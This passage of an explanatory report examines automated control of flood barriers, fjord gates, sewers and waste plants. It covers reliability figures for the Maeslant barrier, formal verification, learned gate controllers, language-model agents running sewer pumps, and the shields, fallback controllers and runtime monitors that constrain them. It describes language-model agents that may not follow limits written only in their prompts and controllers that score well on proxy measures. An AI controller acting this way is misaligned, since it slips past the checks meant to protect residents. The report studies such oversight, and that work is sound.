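NRG's figure was also an estimate. Adding up the tasks' failure probabilities overstates the total if one mistake would make several tasks fail together, and nobody can measure the failure probability of a task that runs once or twice a year. The closures so far could not have shown which analysis was right, because a barrier that fails on 1 demand in 10 still has a better than even chance of passing six yearly tests in a row. NRG's result was still a good reason to stop relying on 1 in 1,000, because that earlier figure depended on an organisation that did not exist.

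### Dikes, repairs and a looser requirement

In Mooyaart's simplest model, the dikes behind the barrier should hold until the water reaches about 3.6 metres, a level the sea exceeds about once in 100 years. A flood then requires both a surge above that level and a barrier that fails to close. This would happen about once in 1,000 years if the barrier fails on 1 demand in 10, once in 10,000 years if it fails on 1 in 100, and once in 100,000 years if it fails on 1 in 1,000. The gates should withstand the sea up to 6.6 metres, a level it exceeds about once in a million years.

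In that model, where the barrier fails to close on 1 demand in 100, those failures account for nearly all the flood risk. Mooyaart's more moderate overall finding is that failure to close accounts for more than 70 per cent of Rotterdam's flood frequency. Either way, making the gates close more reliably would reduce the city's flood risk much more than strengthening them.

After NRG's analysis, Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not meet the 1 in 1,000 requirement. It asked what a weaker requirement would involve, and a 2006 study by the consultancy HKV found that 1 in 100 would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. The agency adopted 1 in 100, which was sensible because dikes hold back water without having to be operated.

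Meeting even the new requirement called for better maintenance, focused on the faults that contribute most to the risk. Rijkswaterstaat also made repair during a closure a formal part of the procedure, so that staff could fix failed hardware or recover failed software while there was still time. If the automatic system failed on 1 demand in 10 and a trained team rescued nine out of ten of those closures, the combined failure rate would be 1 in 100. The designers had removed people because they might decide wrongly under pressure, but freeing a stuck valve is a different job from deciding whether to close the port. The lower failure rate depends on the team being there, having the parts and knowing what to do.

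The barrier has also often missed the 1 in 100 requirement. According to Mooyaart, managers have had continuing difficulty meeting it, and Rijkswaterstaat added an alternative way to control the ballast system, the pumps and valves that sink and raise the gates. According to a Dutch parliamentary paper (Officiële Bekendmakingen), the barrier did not meet the requirements in 2024, and Rijkswaterstaat solved the most urgent problems that September. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026) reported that two of the country's six storm surge barriers failed their legal requirements in 2025, but did not name them.

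In 2022, reliability experts at Rijkswaterstaat also criticised the calculation itself, saying that it leaves out important ways of failing and is too poor in quality to validate. Leaving out any event under an OR gate makes the calculated failure probability too low. A barrier that just meets 1 in 100 on paper is therefore probably somewhat less reliable in practice, unless its engineers have been pessimistic elsewhere.

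Mooyaart responded with a checklist of 85 general improvements, which experts narrow down in stages to the five most promising. When he tried it on an older analysis of the Maeslant barrier, the results included the formal repair procedure that Rijkswaterstaat had already introduced. They also revealed a gap, the chance that many identical ballast parts fail together, and he recommends starting with the test data for those parts. In 2025, he and two colleagues studied storms with several peaks. In these storms, the gates may have to rise to let river water out and then sink again, which adds another chance of equipment failure.

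Sea level rise may push the reliability requirement back towards its original level. Mooyaart compared the cost of making the barrier close more reliably with the costs of dikes and flood damage, and found that a rise of about 25 centimetres could make the best requirement ten times stricter. The same rise would double the number of storm closures, according to his formula. More closures would provide more evidence about how the barrier performs but leave less time for maintenance.

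### Closures in real storms

The barrier has been able to close itself since 1997, but it first did so in a storm at its normal closing level in 2023. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, class all earlier closures as tests or interventions by the operator. The first storm closure came on the night of 8 to 9 November 2007, and Odé (2007) reports that staff were in the control room throughout. In January 2018 Rijkswaterstaat lowered the closing level to force a closure, according to its *Rapport van de stormvloed van 3 en 4 januari 2018*. Dutch Water Sector gives the lower level as 2.6 metres and says the purpose was to test the barrier in stormy conditions.

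Storm Pia placed the first full demand on the barrier on 21 December 2023. *Stormvloed tijdens storm Pia van 21 en 22 december 2023* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024) describes the closure in detail. The decision software paged the operating team at about 01.00, and the team was complete two hours later. The software sent the port a warning at 12.10 and a request to stop shipping at 16.30. The gates floated out at 20.10, as the software had scheduled, and both lay on the bottom by about 21.30. The sea outside peaked at 3.13 metres. The water at Rotterdam reached 2.44 metres, compared with the 3.00 metres forecasters had expected with the barrier open. The gates were back in their docks by about 04.30.

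The software ran the whole closure. The team supervised it, ready to step in if it stopped working or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but neither happened. The closure was a success, but a single success is very weak evidence of reliability, because even a barrier that fails on 1 demand in 10 would close nine times out of ten. The timetable is more informative, because the team had nineteen hours between the page and the closure. That is long enough for many repairs and helps explain why Rijkswaterstaat can count on human recovery.

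The barrier also closes only if the software forecasts a high enough tide. Mooyaart's fuller model uses a typical forecast error of 20 centimetres and a closing threshold of 3.1 metres. On those figures, there is about a 0.6 per cent chance that forecast error alone would leave the barrier open during a surge that peaks at 3.6 metres, just high enough to threaten the dikes. The chance falls as surges get higher and is negligible at 4 metres.

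### The three control programs

Three programs control the barrier. BOS, the decision and support system, decides when to open and close it. BOS collects weather and water measurements, runs flood simulations and applies a script of decision rules. BesW makes most of the movements by controlling the pumps, valves and dock doors. BesL drives the locomobile, the machine that pushes a gate into the waterway and pulls it back. The north and south sides each have a BesW and a BesL.

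All three are conventional software that follows rules people wrote. Goorden and colleagues report that BOS has the highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, and that the chance of an unjustified failure to close or open was to be below 1 in 100,000.

To reach that standard, its developers in the 1990s used formal methods, which describe a program in mathematical notation so that its properties can be proved or disproved. They specified data and operations in a language called Z. For three critical parts of BOS, they described the order of events in another language, Promela, and ran a model checker called Spin. A model checker examines the states that a modelled system can reach, to find out whether a stated property always holds.

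The developers then wrote the program by hand. Years later, researchers compared the code that detects excessive water levels with its Z specification and found some discrepancies. The developers had never put the BOS script, which contains the decision rules, into formal notation, so proofs about the other parts could not reveal a mistake in it.

Goorden and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap with supervisory control synthesis. Engineers describe what the equipment can do and what it must never do, and a tool derives a controller that follows those rules. The tool took only a few seconds to derive one from 19 component models and 95 requirement models. Finding the right requirements was harder. At first they required the harbour control centre to confirm a message before water could enter the docks, which could have left Rotterdam open to the sea if the message went unanswered. Barrier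 experts told them that BOS should instead give a warning and carry on if no confirmation arrives in time.

The most thorough check so far is *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BesW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025). It translates the detailed design of BesW, which contains 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a formal model of about 5,000 lines. The model has 4.98 × 10¹⁴ possible states. Visiting them all at a million per second would take almost sixteen years, so the tools first simplified the model. They then checked each property within forty minutes.

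The researchers checked 40 properties. One was that the step of opening a dock door finishes if and only if at least two limit switches indicate that the door is open. Thirty-six properties held as first written, and three held after the researchers refined them. Barrier experts had deliberately made one of those three false to test the method, which caught the error. The last property required the dock pumps to stay off when a gate was out of position. It failed because it came from an old specification that no longer applied, not because the control program was faulty.

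The work uncovered a fault in the design document. When some pumps break down, the specified logic can switch on more pumps than the electricity budget allows. A yearly test would probably miss this fault because it appears only with particular combinations of failures. The proofs are limited because the model uses a small set of water levels, leaves out some combinations of broken pumps and valves, and assumes that BOS sends its commands in a sensible order. They also cover only the specification, so a programmer could still implement it wrongly. A similar study of BesL found four properties that were false because of errors in its functional description. It could not check some others because the model was too large.

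These models should be useful soon, because the software is due for replacement. In a 2007 article, Odé already expected a new control system between 2012 and 2015. In September 2026, the Dutch government sent parliament an advisory council's review of the project to replace BesW, according to 1848.nl's *Resultaten Onderzoek Adviescollege ICT-toetsing naar vervanging BESW (Bediening- en Besturingssysteem Waterweg)* (2026). The original Z and Promela specifications may be of limited help with the rest, because Goorden and colleagues found that Rijkswaterstaat's industrial partners no longer knew these languages well enough to understand them fully.

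Harold van Waveren, a senior flood-safety adviser at Rijkswaterstaat, told EenVandaag in October 2026 that the greatest risk lies in the software. He added that staff could ignore it and close the barrier by hand. This is a valuable fallback if BOS makes a wrong decision, but it helps less if a pump has failed. Beers and colleagues write that staff can control the devices manually on site only if BesW allows it. Some faults in BesW might therefore obstruct staff trying to work around it, though the alternative ballast control may partly protect against this.

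The barrier's successful closures are not evidence that a learned controller would be safe, because none of them involved one. A learned version of BOS would face the same shortage of real demands. Its developers could run 3,000 simulated storms in an afternoon, but a perfect score would show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 only for the simulated barrier, in the kinds of storm they had thought to simulate. The 2003 dispute was about the real barrier's software tasks and maintenance organisation. Formal verification would also be harder, because the method Beers and colleagues used starts from explicit rules, which a neural network does not have. Engineers could still apply that method to conventional logic around the network, such as a rule that closes the gates above a measured water level whatever the network recommends.

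## Learned control of gates, pumps and sewers, and the limits placed on it

The programs that control the Rotterdam barrier follow rules that people wrote, so an engineer can read and object to them. A learned controller also follows rules, but a computer finds them by trial and error in a simulation. Kristjansen and colleagues used this approach for the 14 gates at Hvide Sande, which separate the North Sea from Ringkøbing Fjord, and they describe their set-up in enough detail for readers to judge the results.

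### Learning to work the gates

Their simulated fjord is a simple one. Water enters from the streams and passes through the gates in either direction, so the level h changes at the rate

dh/dt = (Q_gates + Q_streams) / A_fjord,

where A_fjord is the surface area of the fjord. The flow through the gates follows the square-root formula given earlier, so four times the difference in level between fjord and sea only doubles the flow. The constant K is 3.8 for water coming in and 3.5 for water going out. Under otherwise equal conditions, the gates therefore admit about 9 per cent more water than they release.

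Every ten minutes the controller chooses to open no gates, one gate or all 14, the settings operators mostly use today. Over three days it makes 432 decisions, so there are about 10²⁰⁶ possible sequences, far too many to try them all.

The Danish Coastal Authority, which is responsible for the gates, supplied an informal specification. The researchers derived six requirements from it.

| Requirement | Kind | Reason |
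|---|---|---|
| Keep the fjord between 0 and 25 centimetres above the Danish reference level | Safety | Low water dries out nesting sites, and high water floods homes |
| Let sea water in only when the wind exceeds 8 metres a second | Safety | Wind mixes the salt water with the fresh |
| Close the gates when the two levels differ by more than a metre | Safety | The force could damage the gates permanently |
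| Keep a gate open when the two levels are within 10 centimetres | Performance | Fish can migrate |
| Move the gates as seldom as possible | Performance | Movement wears the equipment |
| Close the gates for approaching boats | Performance | Currents make it harder to reach the lock |

The simulation builds in the limits on wind and on the difference in level, so the controller cannot choose an action that breaks them. (One gate may stay open for the fish in a light wind.) The other four requirements enter a cost, which the learning program tries to make as small as possible:

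cost = 1,000,000 × (minutes outside the band) + 0.1 × (squared waiting times of boats) + 20 × (gate changes) + 1 × (minutes needlessly closed to fish).

Under these weights, a minute outside the band counts as much as 50,000 gate changes, and one gate change counts as much as 20 minutes of blocked migration. A boat's 10-minute wait adds 10 penalty points, and a 40-minute wait adds 160.

The program uses Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates the total penalty that will follow each action in each situation. It corrects the estimate after every simulated step. Because water levels vary continuously, the program divides them into ranges and splits a range where a finer distinction matters. The result is a decision tree that picks an action based on the level of the fjord, the level of the sea, the wind speed and whether a boat is waiting. Learning one tree took 6,000 simulated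 runs of the same three days, or 49 simulated years, and about an hour of computing.

The program learns a new tree for each weather forecast, in a simulation where the forecast determines how the sea and wind behave. The old tree stays in use until the new one is ready. Because the forecast is built into the simulation and is not an input to the tree, the program does not have to train for every possible forecast.

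For comparison, the researchers and the coastal authority wrote fixed rules based on the authority's internal guidelines. They tested both controllers on three periods from 2018.

| Three-day period | Time in band, fixed rules | Time in band, learned | Gate changes, fixed rules | Gate changes, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tides | 63% | 100% | 26 | 40 |
| Low sea | 82% | 100% | 36 | 37 |
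| High sea | 77% | 100% | 26 | 32 |

Boats waited at most about nine minutes on average under either controller, and fish could pass for at least 95 per cent of the suitable time. The learned controllers kept the fjord in its band but caused more wear on the gates, especially in normal tides.

### What the simulated fjord leaves out

The difference between 63 and 100 per cent is much smaller than it looks. In normal tides, the fixed rules never let the fjord fall more than a millimetre below the band. They open every gate whenever the fjord is above zero and can drain to the sea, so the water settles at the bottom of the band and spends a third of the time just under it. If the rules had stopped draining at 1 centimetre, they would probably have scored close to 100 per cent too. The figures also don't measure how well the present operators do, since operators can use forecasts and the fixed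 rules cannot.

The high-sea period is better evidence for learned control. The fixed rules let sea water in until the fjord reaches 25 centimetres, which left no room for water from the streams when high seas then prevented drainage for more than a day. The fjord peaked 2 centimetres above the limit. Under the learned controller, which had trained on the coming high water, it peaked at 17 centimetres.

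But the controller had trained on almost the same weather it was tested on. Kristjansen and colleagues used the actual 2018 record as the forecast, and during training they added random errors of at most 5 millimetres to the sea level and half a metre per second to the wind speed. Forecasts for the Rotterdam barrier are typically wrong by about 20 centimetres, forty times the largest sea-level error used in training. The simulated errors also changed at every ten-minute reading, so they largely cancelled out, whereas when a real storm arrives three hours early, the forecast stays wrong for hours. The tests included no forecast errors. The researchers also report no test in which the controller relearned as forecasts changed, although relearning is the central idea of the method.

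The learned controller and the fixed rules were also tested in the same simulated fjord where the learned controller had been trained. Roboticists call the difference between a simulation and the real system the sim-to-real gap, and much of that gap is known at Hvide Sande. The simulated surface is flat, but in strong wind, water piles up at one end of the real fjord, and sensor readings can differ by 70 centimetres. If the average level is 12.5 centimetres, the middle of the band, and the surface slopes evenly, one end lies about 22 centimetres below the band and the other about 22 centimetres above it. No gate setting can keep the whole fjord within the 25-centimetre band in such weather. The wind requirement also makes the controller admit most of its sea water when the wind is strong, which is when the flat surface is least realistic.

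Some quantities are missing because nobody measures them often enough. Salt matters to wildlife, but salinity data arrive only once a week, so the wind requirement stands in for it. No equipment counts the fish, so the authority uses the time that gates are open as a substitute. A controller can score well on that measure without letting more fish through.

### Weights as political choices

In a second experiment, Kristjansen and colleagues varied the penalty for leaving the band from 10 to 1,000,000 points a minute. They trained 50 controllers for each combination of penalty and period, 900 in all. The worst controller was outside the band for about 0.55 per cent of the time, or 24 minutes in three days, and only by millimetres. Almost all violations occurred with penalties below 1,000 points a minute.

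So the original penalty was about a thousand times larger than it had to be. With larger penalties, the maximum wait for boats rose, in the worst cases beyond 40 minutes, and the gates were shut more often when fish could have passed. This is probably because, when one bad minute loses a million points, the program needs far more training to distinguish a strategy that moves the gates 30 times from one that moves them 60 times.

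The researchers leave the other weights to future work and remark that different owners would want different balances, "making the choice of weights a political matter". They are right, and the cost function contains political choices beyond its four weights. It counts minutes outside the band but not how far outside the water is. An hour at 1 millimetre above the limit counts the same as an hour at half a metre above it, so once a violation is unavoidable, the cost function gives the program no incentive to keep it small. Water that is too low also counts the same as water that is too high, so a dried-out nesting site is treated as equal to a flooded living room. Someone might defend that choice, but it probably wasn't deliberate.

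Human operators make such trade-offs too, and their priorities can end up in court. After the 2011 flood in Brisbane, residents sued over how engineers had operated the dams. A cost function at least puts the priorities in writing before a flood. A harbour master or a conservation group could then ask why each gate change is penalised 20 points rather than 5, but only if the operator publishes the weights. Preferably, the operator would also publish how each choice of weights affects water levels, boats and fish, because few people can tell from a weight of 0.1 how long they will wait at a lock.

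### Language-model agents at the sewer pumps

In the ten storms that Tian and colleagues simulated, the system spilled a total of 1.17 million cubic metres under the old water-level rules, 264,000 under the language-model agents and 172,000 under the idealised MPC. The MPC had complete measurements and error-free rain forecasts, while the agents had measurements from only 13 places. The MPC's result is therefore a rough limit on how well any controller could do, and the agents came fairly close to it.

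The ten storms in the test, however, come from only four spells of weather in one city. Three belong to one spell of rain in late June 2015 and five to another between 29 June and 6 July 2016, with overlapping time windows. The hourly rainfall comes from a reconstruction of past weather on a grid of about 25 kilometres. Averages over such an area smooth out the short local cloudbursts that can fill a sewer within minutes.

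The language model's contribution is also unclear. According to the instructions Tian and colleagues published, the model corrects pump commands already proposed by a reinforcement-learning controller. They compare the complete system with the old rules and the MPC, but not with the reinforcement-learning controller alone. A sample log for the first storm marks all 1,069 time steps as too early for the model's advice. If the log comes from the run behind the published figure, most of the 75 per cent reduction in that storm must have come from something other than that advice.

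The same instructions also limit what the model may do. It may switch pumps on but never off, it should leave the storm-water pumps as they are, and it should not start heavy pumping more than an hour before the rain. Because these limits are written in the prompt, the text that a language model receives, the model can fail to follow them. A final check can restore the old rules, but it judges the timing through a second request to a language model. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce most of these limits without exception.

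Errors in a prompt can also go unnoticed. According to the prompt, the existing rules start the first pumps at one station when the water reaches 3 metres. In the table of the actual rules, the first pump starts at 0.8 metres and the second at 1 metre. Unless the two documents measure from different reference points, the model received a wrong description of the system it was helping to run. A conventional program with the wrong number would make repeatable errors that a test could catch, but it is much harder to predict how a wrong number in the background information will affect a language model's output.

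Tian and colleagues tested one form of unpredictability by replacing words in the prompts with near-synonyms, such as "alert" for "early warning" and "precipitation" for "rainfall", and rerunning the simulations with four different language models. The results changed for every model. For the most consistent model, the standard deviation was 4.8 per cent of the average result, which is small compared with the gain over the old rules. Even a small change is odd, because a city's flood volume shouldn't depend on which synonym a forecaster uses. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the four models, but a test on so few storms could easily miss one.

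### Predictive and learned control in the field

Cities have controlled sewers in real time for decades. In *Real time control of urban wastewater systems*, Schütze, Campisano and colleagues (2004) reported that it had worked in practice in several large-scale cases, including Québec's. Engineers have also put model predictive control (MPC) into service in Barcelona and Luxembourg. But few cities use predictive control for their sewers, and most automatically controlled sewers still react to measured water levels.

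Model predictive control (MPC) needs a good model of the network, current measurements to start each calculation from, and staff to keep the model up to date as the city changes. Smaller utilities often can't afford this. The gains may also be modest where the existing control is already good. In Kolding, Denmark, engineers tested MPC offline on 120 rain events and found that it reduced overflow by about 10 per cent compared with the tuned system already in use. Gains of 80 or 90 per cent over simple water-level rules reflect the weakness of those rules as much as the quality of the new controller.

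Learned controllers for sewers and flood gates have rarely been used outside simulation. Treatment plants such as K-water's are further along, probably because a treatment process runs every day and produces plenty of data under ordinary conditions. Storm sewers and sea gates matter most on a few days a year. Tian and colleagues attribute the slow spread of real-time control in general to sparse sensors and heavy computation. Learned control faces a further obstacle, because good average performance in simulation does not assure a city that the controller will work in the worst storm.

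### Why a large penalty is not a guarantee

A high penalty for leaving the band does not make a violation impossible, because the program minimises the average penalty. Suppose one strategy always stays within the band, while another makes 30 fewer gate changes in every three-day period, saving 600 points, but leaves the band for one minute in one period out of 10,000. At a million points a minute, the violation adds only 100 points per period on average, so the second strategy has the lower average penalty.

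A penalty of ten million would reverse the result, but only if the violation occurred during training. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run has about a 55 per cent chance of never occurring in 6,000 runs, in which case the penalty has no effect on what the program learns. If the simulation leaves out the cause of the violation, such as a tilted water surface, more runs will not help.

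A shield is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks each command before the machinery carries it out and blocks or replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. To build one, engineers specify which states are unsafe and the worst the surroundings can do. A program then computes the recoverable states, those from which some sequence of commands will avoid every unsafe state whatever the surroundings do within those limits. The shield permits a command only if every state that could follow is recoverable.

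Suppose a tank can hold 10,000 cubic metres and now contains 7,000. The worst storm the engineers allow for brings 1,200 cubic metres in each of five time steps, and the pumps can remove 800 per step, so the tank gains 400 per step with the pumps running and 1,200 with them off. If three steps of the storm remain, the tank is recoverable up to 10,000 − 3 × 400 = 8,800 cubic metres.

Suppose a learned controller keeps proposing to leave the pumps off to save electricity. In the worst storm, the shield would act as follows.

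| Step | Level before | Level after, if pumps stay off | Highest recoverable level after this step | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 8,200 | 8,400 | Permits |
| 2 | 8,200 | 9,400 | 8,800 | Starts the pumps |
| 3 | 8,600 | 9,800 | 9,200 | Keeps them on |
| 4 | 9,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | Keeps them on |
| 5 | 9,400 | 10,600 | 10,000 | Keeps them on |

The tank peaks at 9,800 cubic metres. If the pumps had stayed off for a second step, it would have reached 10,600 and spilled, even with every pump running from then on. When the shield overrides the controller, the tank still has 1,800 cubic metres of free space, and an ordinary alarm set at 95 per cent would not yet have sounded. The shield intervenes less in a milder storm because it starts each calculation from the measured level. If only 600 cubic metres arrive in the first step, the tank holds 7,600, and the shield allows the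 controller to leave the pumps off for a second step.

Like the float switch in the storm tank described earlier, the shield does not depend on how good the learned controller is. Kristjansen and colleagues plan to add a shield to their controller. The controller's built-in limits on wind and on the difference in level already do a small part of a shield's job by removing forbidden actions.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

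A fallback controller takes over completely until the danger has passed, whereas a shield only corrects single commands. In this arrangement, which engineers call Simplex, a capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, a simple and well-understood one stands by, and a monitor switches between them. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) applies the idea to machines that learn while they operate, including a four-legged robot, with the learning program as the "student" and the trusted controller as the "teacher".

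In their design, the teacher takes over at a boundary well inside the safe limits, because computers, communication links and motors take time to respond. It has to keep the machine within the safe limits, use only commands the equipment can carry out, and bring the machine back inside the inner boundary before it returns control. In the tank example, delay alone can use up the whole margin. If the pumps need a full time step to start, an order given in step 2 takes effect in step 3, and the tank spills. To prevent this, the order would have to go out in step 1, when the tank is only 70 per cent full.

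For sewers, the obvious candidate for the trusted controller is the old set of water-level rules, to which the system of Tian and colleagues can return. The rules are simple and have been used for years, but they do not always prevent flooding. In the ten simulated storms, the sewer spilled more than four times as much under the rules as under the agents. Returning to the rules keeps the city from being worse off than before, provided that the learned controller has not already put the sewer into a state they were never designed for.

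Mao and colleagues also point out that earlier designs assume the trusted controller is safe, even though its safety usually rests on a physical model that can be wrong in freezing rain or on unfamiliar ground. If that model shares a mistake with the simulation used to train the learned controller, the trusted controller can fail in the same conditions as the one it is meant to take over from.

### When the assumptions fail

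The tank's shield is based on a maximum inflow of 1,200 cubic metres per step, and it allows the pumps to stay off in step 1. If 1,300 cubic metres arrive per step instead, the tank reaches 10,300 cubic metres and spills. If the pumps had run from the start, the same storm would have filled the tank to only 9,500. A shield based on a wrong assumption can therefore allow the decision that causes an overflow. With the pumps off in step 1, any inflow above 1,240 cubic metres per step, about 3 per cent more than assumed, would cause a spill.

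Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of failure on a textbook problem, a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run after a high-water reading, but it must be off after a methane reading because it could set off an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and on that assumption both rules can always hold.

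The researchers trained several controllers while the assumption held, then let the two hazards coincide. The table gives the share of runs in which each controller met the requirements.

| Controller | Assumption true | Assumption broken |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller built from the original rules | 100% | 0% |
| Learned controller with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% |
| Two learned controllers trained with safety constraints but no shield | 100% | 1% |
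| Learned controller with a shield that repairs itself | 100% | 100% |

When water and methane are both present, one rule requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off, so the fixed shield has no permitted command left. In this version, the shield then let the learned controller's command through unchecked. The controllers trained with constraints did no better. Their perfect record in training would have looked convincing in a test report, but they had trained in a mine where the two hazards never occurred together.

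In a second test, a submarine video game, the researchers made oxygen run out faster than the shield was designed for, and the fixed shield failed again. This time the controllers trained with constraints never ran out of oxygen, but they had learned to take so few risks that they scored little more than a third as much as the controller with the self-repairing shield. Penalties and constraints can thus carry over to new conditions, but nobody could have known beforehand in which of the two tests they would.

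The self-repairing shield monitors for events that its assumptions exclude. When it detects one, it pauses the controller while a program looks for a weaker specification that can be satisfied. The program weakens the assumptions first, and the safety requirements only if necessary. For the mine, it changed the rule on pumping to "run after high water unless there is methane". The 100 per cent in the table measures compliance with this weaker rule, which allows the mine to stay flooded for as long as the gas remains. To guarantee that the water would eventually go down, the researchers had to add an assumption that the air always clears at some point for at least two time steps.

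Ranking explosion prevention above flood prevention is sensible in a mine. In a city, the equivalent choice might be whether to spill sewage into a river or let it back up into basements, and an automatic repair in the middle of a storm is a poor way to make it. The check for contradictions is probably the more useful part of the method for cities, and engineers can run it at their desks. It would flag the conflict at Hvide Sande between the safe band and the one-metre rule, so people could decide in advance which requirement gives way. However, the check only finds conflicts within the model. The present simulation of Hvide Sande treats the fjord's surface as flat, and a shield that used it would rest on the same assumption.

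### Shields that accept some risk

The shields described so far block every command that could lead to a bad outcome. This is often too strict for a flood defence, because some storm, however unlikely, can overwhelm any pump, and a shield that accounted for every such storm would block almost every command. A probabilistic shield instead aims to keep the probability of a bad outcome below a stated limit, such as one overflow in 100 storms.

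An older type of probabilistic shield blocks a command if it is much riskier than the safest one available at that moment. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such shields do not guarantee any limit on the total risk. If three commands each add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of an overflow, the shield may allow all of them, even though together they exceed a limit of 1 per cent.

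Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can always keep the risk below the limit without sometimes interfering with a controller that is already safe enough. Their proof uses a small example, which can be restated in terms of storms. Half of all storms come from the west and half from the south, and in either kind the controller can act safely or act in a way that certainly causes a flood. Suppose the limit allows floods in half of all storms, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. A controller that acts unsafely only in western storms meets the limit, as does one that acts unsafely only in southern storms, but one that acts unsafely in both floods the city every time. When a controller proposes an unsafe action in a western storm, the shield can't distinguish between the first and third controllers, because it has no information about what the controller would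 do in a southern storm. A shield that permits unsafe actions in both kinds of storm therefore lets the third controller flood the city too often, while one that blocks them in either kind interferes with a controller that meets the limit.

Every probabilistic shield therefore has to give up either a guaranteed limit on total risk or some of the controller's freedom to act. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have behaved as safely as possible in situations that did not arise. It seldom interferes, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations. It keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a strict shield.

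Their preferred solution starts with a strict shield and adds permissions one at a time, based on the actions the controller has attempted. Before adding each permission, a program computes the worst total risk that the enlarged set would allow, and rejects the permission if that risk exceeds the limit. The shield may change only between runs, because changes during a run can let the total risk rise above the limit. The order of the permissions also matters, because early ones take up risk that might have been better allotted to later ones. In a sewer network, the district whose pumps were considered first could get the larger share of the tolerated risk.

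The guarantee also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. If engineers estimate the chance of a severe storm at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 30, a shield can calculate correctly and still allow about three times the intended risk.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Every shield relies on a model, so it would help to know when the real system no longer matches that model. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor for this purpose in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. It applies where engineers have proved a system safe with a certificate, a number computed from the system's state that should fall on average at a known rate. Because the number can rise by chance at any one step, the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps, which it does in the form of a betting game.

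One example is a robot climbing a hill, which a model predicts will slip back on one step in four. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. At each step it bets some of its money on a slip, winning 75 per cent of the bet if the robot slips and losing 25 per cent if it does not. If the model is right, no betting strategy makes money on average, and an alarm set to go off when the account reaches 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. If the robot slips more often than the model predicts, a good betting strategy will tend to grow the account until the alarm goes off.

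A low rate of false alarms is valuable in a control room, because staff soon learn to ignore a device that often raises them. But the method puts no limit on how long a real problem can go unnoticed. Even if the monitor bets everything each time, the robot has to slip nine times in a row before the account passes 100. A pump that wears out over months would leave enough evidence, but a storm like the one in the tank example lasts only five steps, and the second already decides whether the tank spills. Months of dry weather before the storm would not help much, because a model can predict ordinary days perfectly and still be wrong about the inflow in a storm.

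## Waste collection, sorting and incineration

The shield for a storm tank is based on a stated maximum inflow. A waste plant has no such figure because its input is uncontrolled. Households and shops decide what goes into the bins, and nobody checks the contents before the truck tips its load. One load may be wet grass cuttings, and the next may be dry plastic with a power bank in it.

### Collection

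AI is first used to choose which bins to empty. An ultrasonic sensor under the lid measures how full the bin is and sends the reading by radio. Software combines the readings with traffic and truck positions to plan a route. Olawade, in *Data Infrastructure*, cites research in which such routing cut driving distance by up to 36.8 per cent and costs by up to 13.35 per cent. He also reports a quarter fewer collection trips in Beijing and 30 per cent fewer overflows. These figures are second-hand, and those given as "up to" are best cases. Costs plausibly fall less than distance because a shorter route still needs a truck and a crew.

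Olawade states that collection planning requires 95 per cent accuracy. If that means the share of readings that are correct, a city with 1,000 bins would still have 50 wrong readings at any time. A sensor stuck on "empty" could keep a bin off the route for weeks. A simple rule outside the software, such as emptying every bin at least once a week whatever its sensor reads, would limit the harm.

Driverless sweepers are more developed than driverless collection trucks. The Chinese company WeRide began testing sweepers on public roads in Guangzhou in 2022. Sweeping suits automation because the vehicle moves slowly. With half a second to react and moderate braking, a vehicle at 10 kilometres an hour stops in under 3 metres, while one at 50 needs about 39 metres.

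Collection trucks also move slowly, but people work within arm's reach of them. In 2017 Volvo and the Swedish waste company Renova tested a truck that reversed by itself from bin to bin along a mapped route while the driver walked ahead of it and emptied the bins. The driver no longer had to climb in and out of the cab and could better see the street behind the truck, but had to walk in the path of a heavy reversing vehicle and rely on its sensors to stop it.

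Refuse collection killed about 41 workers per 100,000 in the United States in 2023, more than ten times the average rate for all jobs. Even at that rate, a depot with 100 collectors would expect about one death every 24 years, so it can learn almost nothing about whether a driverless truck is safer from a few accident-free months. Most of the published evidence on these trucks comes from the companies that make them.

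### Sorting robots

Kawasaki sells a robot that sorts glass bottles by colour. A camera photographs the conveyor, a neural network identifies each bottle's colour and the point at which to grip it, and an arm with seven suction pads lifts the bottle into a chute. In a test on the hand-sorting line of a working plant, the network found 1,309 of 1,347 bottles, or 97.2 per cent, and identified the colour of all 1,309 correctly. This result shows with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate for colour is below about 1 in 440, by the calculation used earlier for the Rotterdam barrier.

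The engineers accepted some missed bottles to avoid colour mistakes, because a missed bottle goes on to a human sorter, while a brown bottle among the clear ones spoils the glass. The robot works at about half a person's pace, so for now it assists the sorters rather than replacing them.

Kawasaki's 97.2 per cent measures recognition only. *A.R.I.S* (2026) describes an electronic-waste sorter that removes each piece with a paddle, and its results include this step. In controlled trials, the sorter recovered 89 per cent of metals, 85 per cent of circuit boards and 79 per cent of plastics, but had trouble detecting very small fragments. Olawade quotes accuracies from 72.8 to 99.95 per cent for AI sorting in general. This wide range probably reflects differences in the tests and the waste as much as in the machines.

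Robots can keep people away from needles, broken glass and leaking batteries, but they add a moving arm to a crowded workplace. Kawasaki's robot, which has soft parts on its surface and can detect a collision, works beside people without a fence. Faster robots usually work behind guards, and the main danger is that somebody reaches in to clear a jam. A switch cuts the power when the guard opens, and it should work even if the vision software has failed.

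### Burning a fuel that keeps changing

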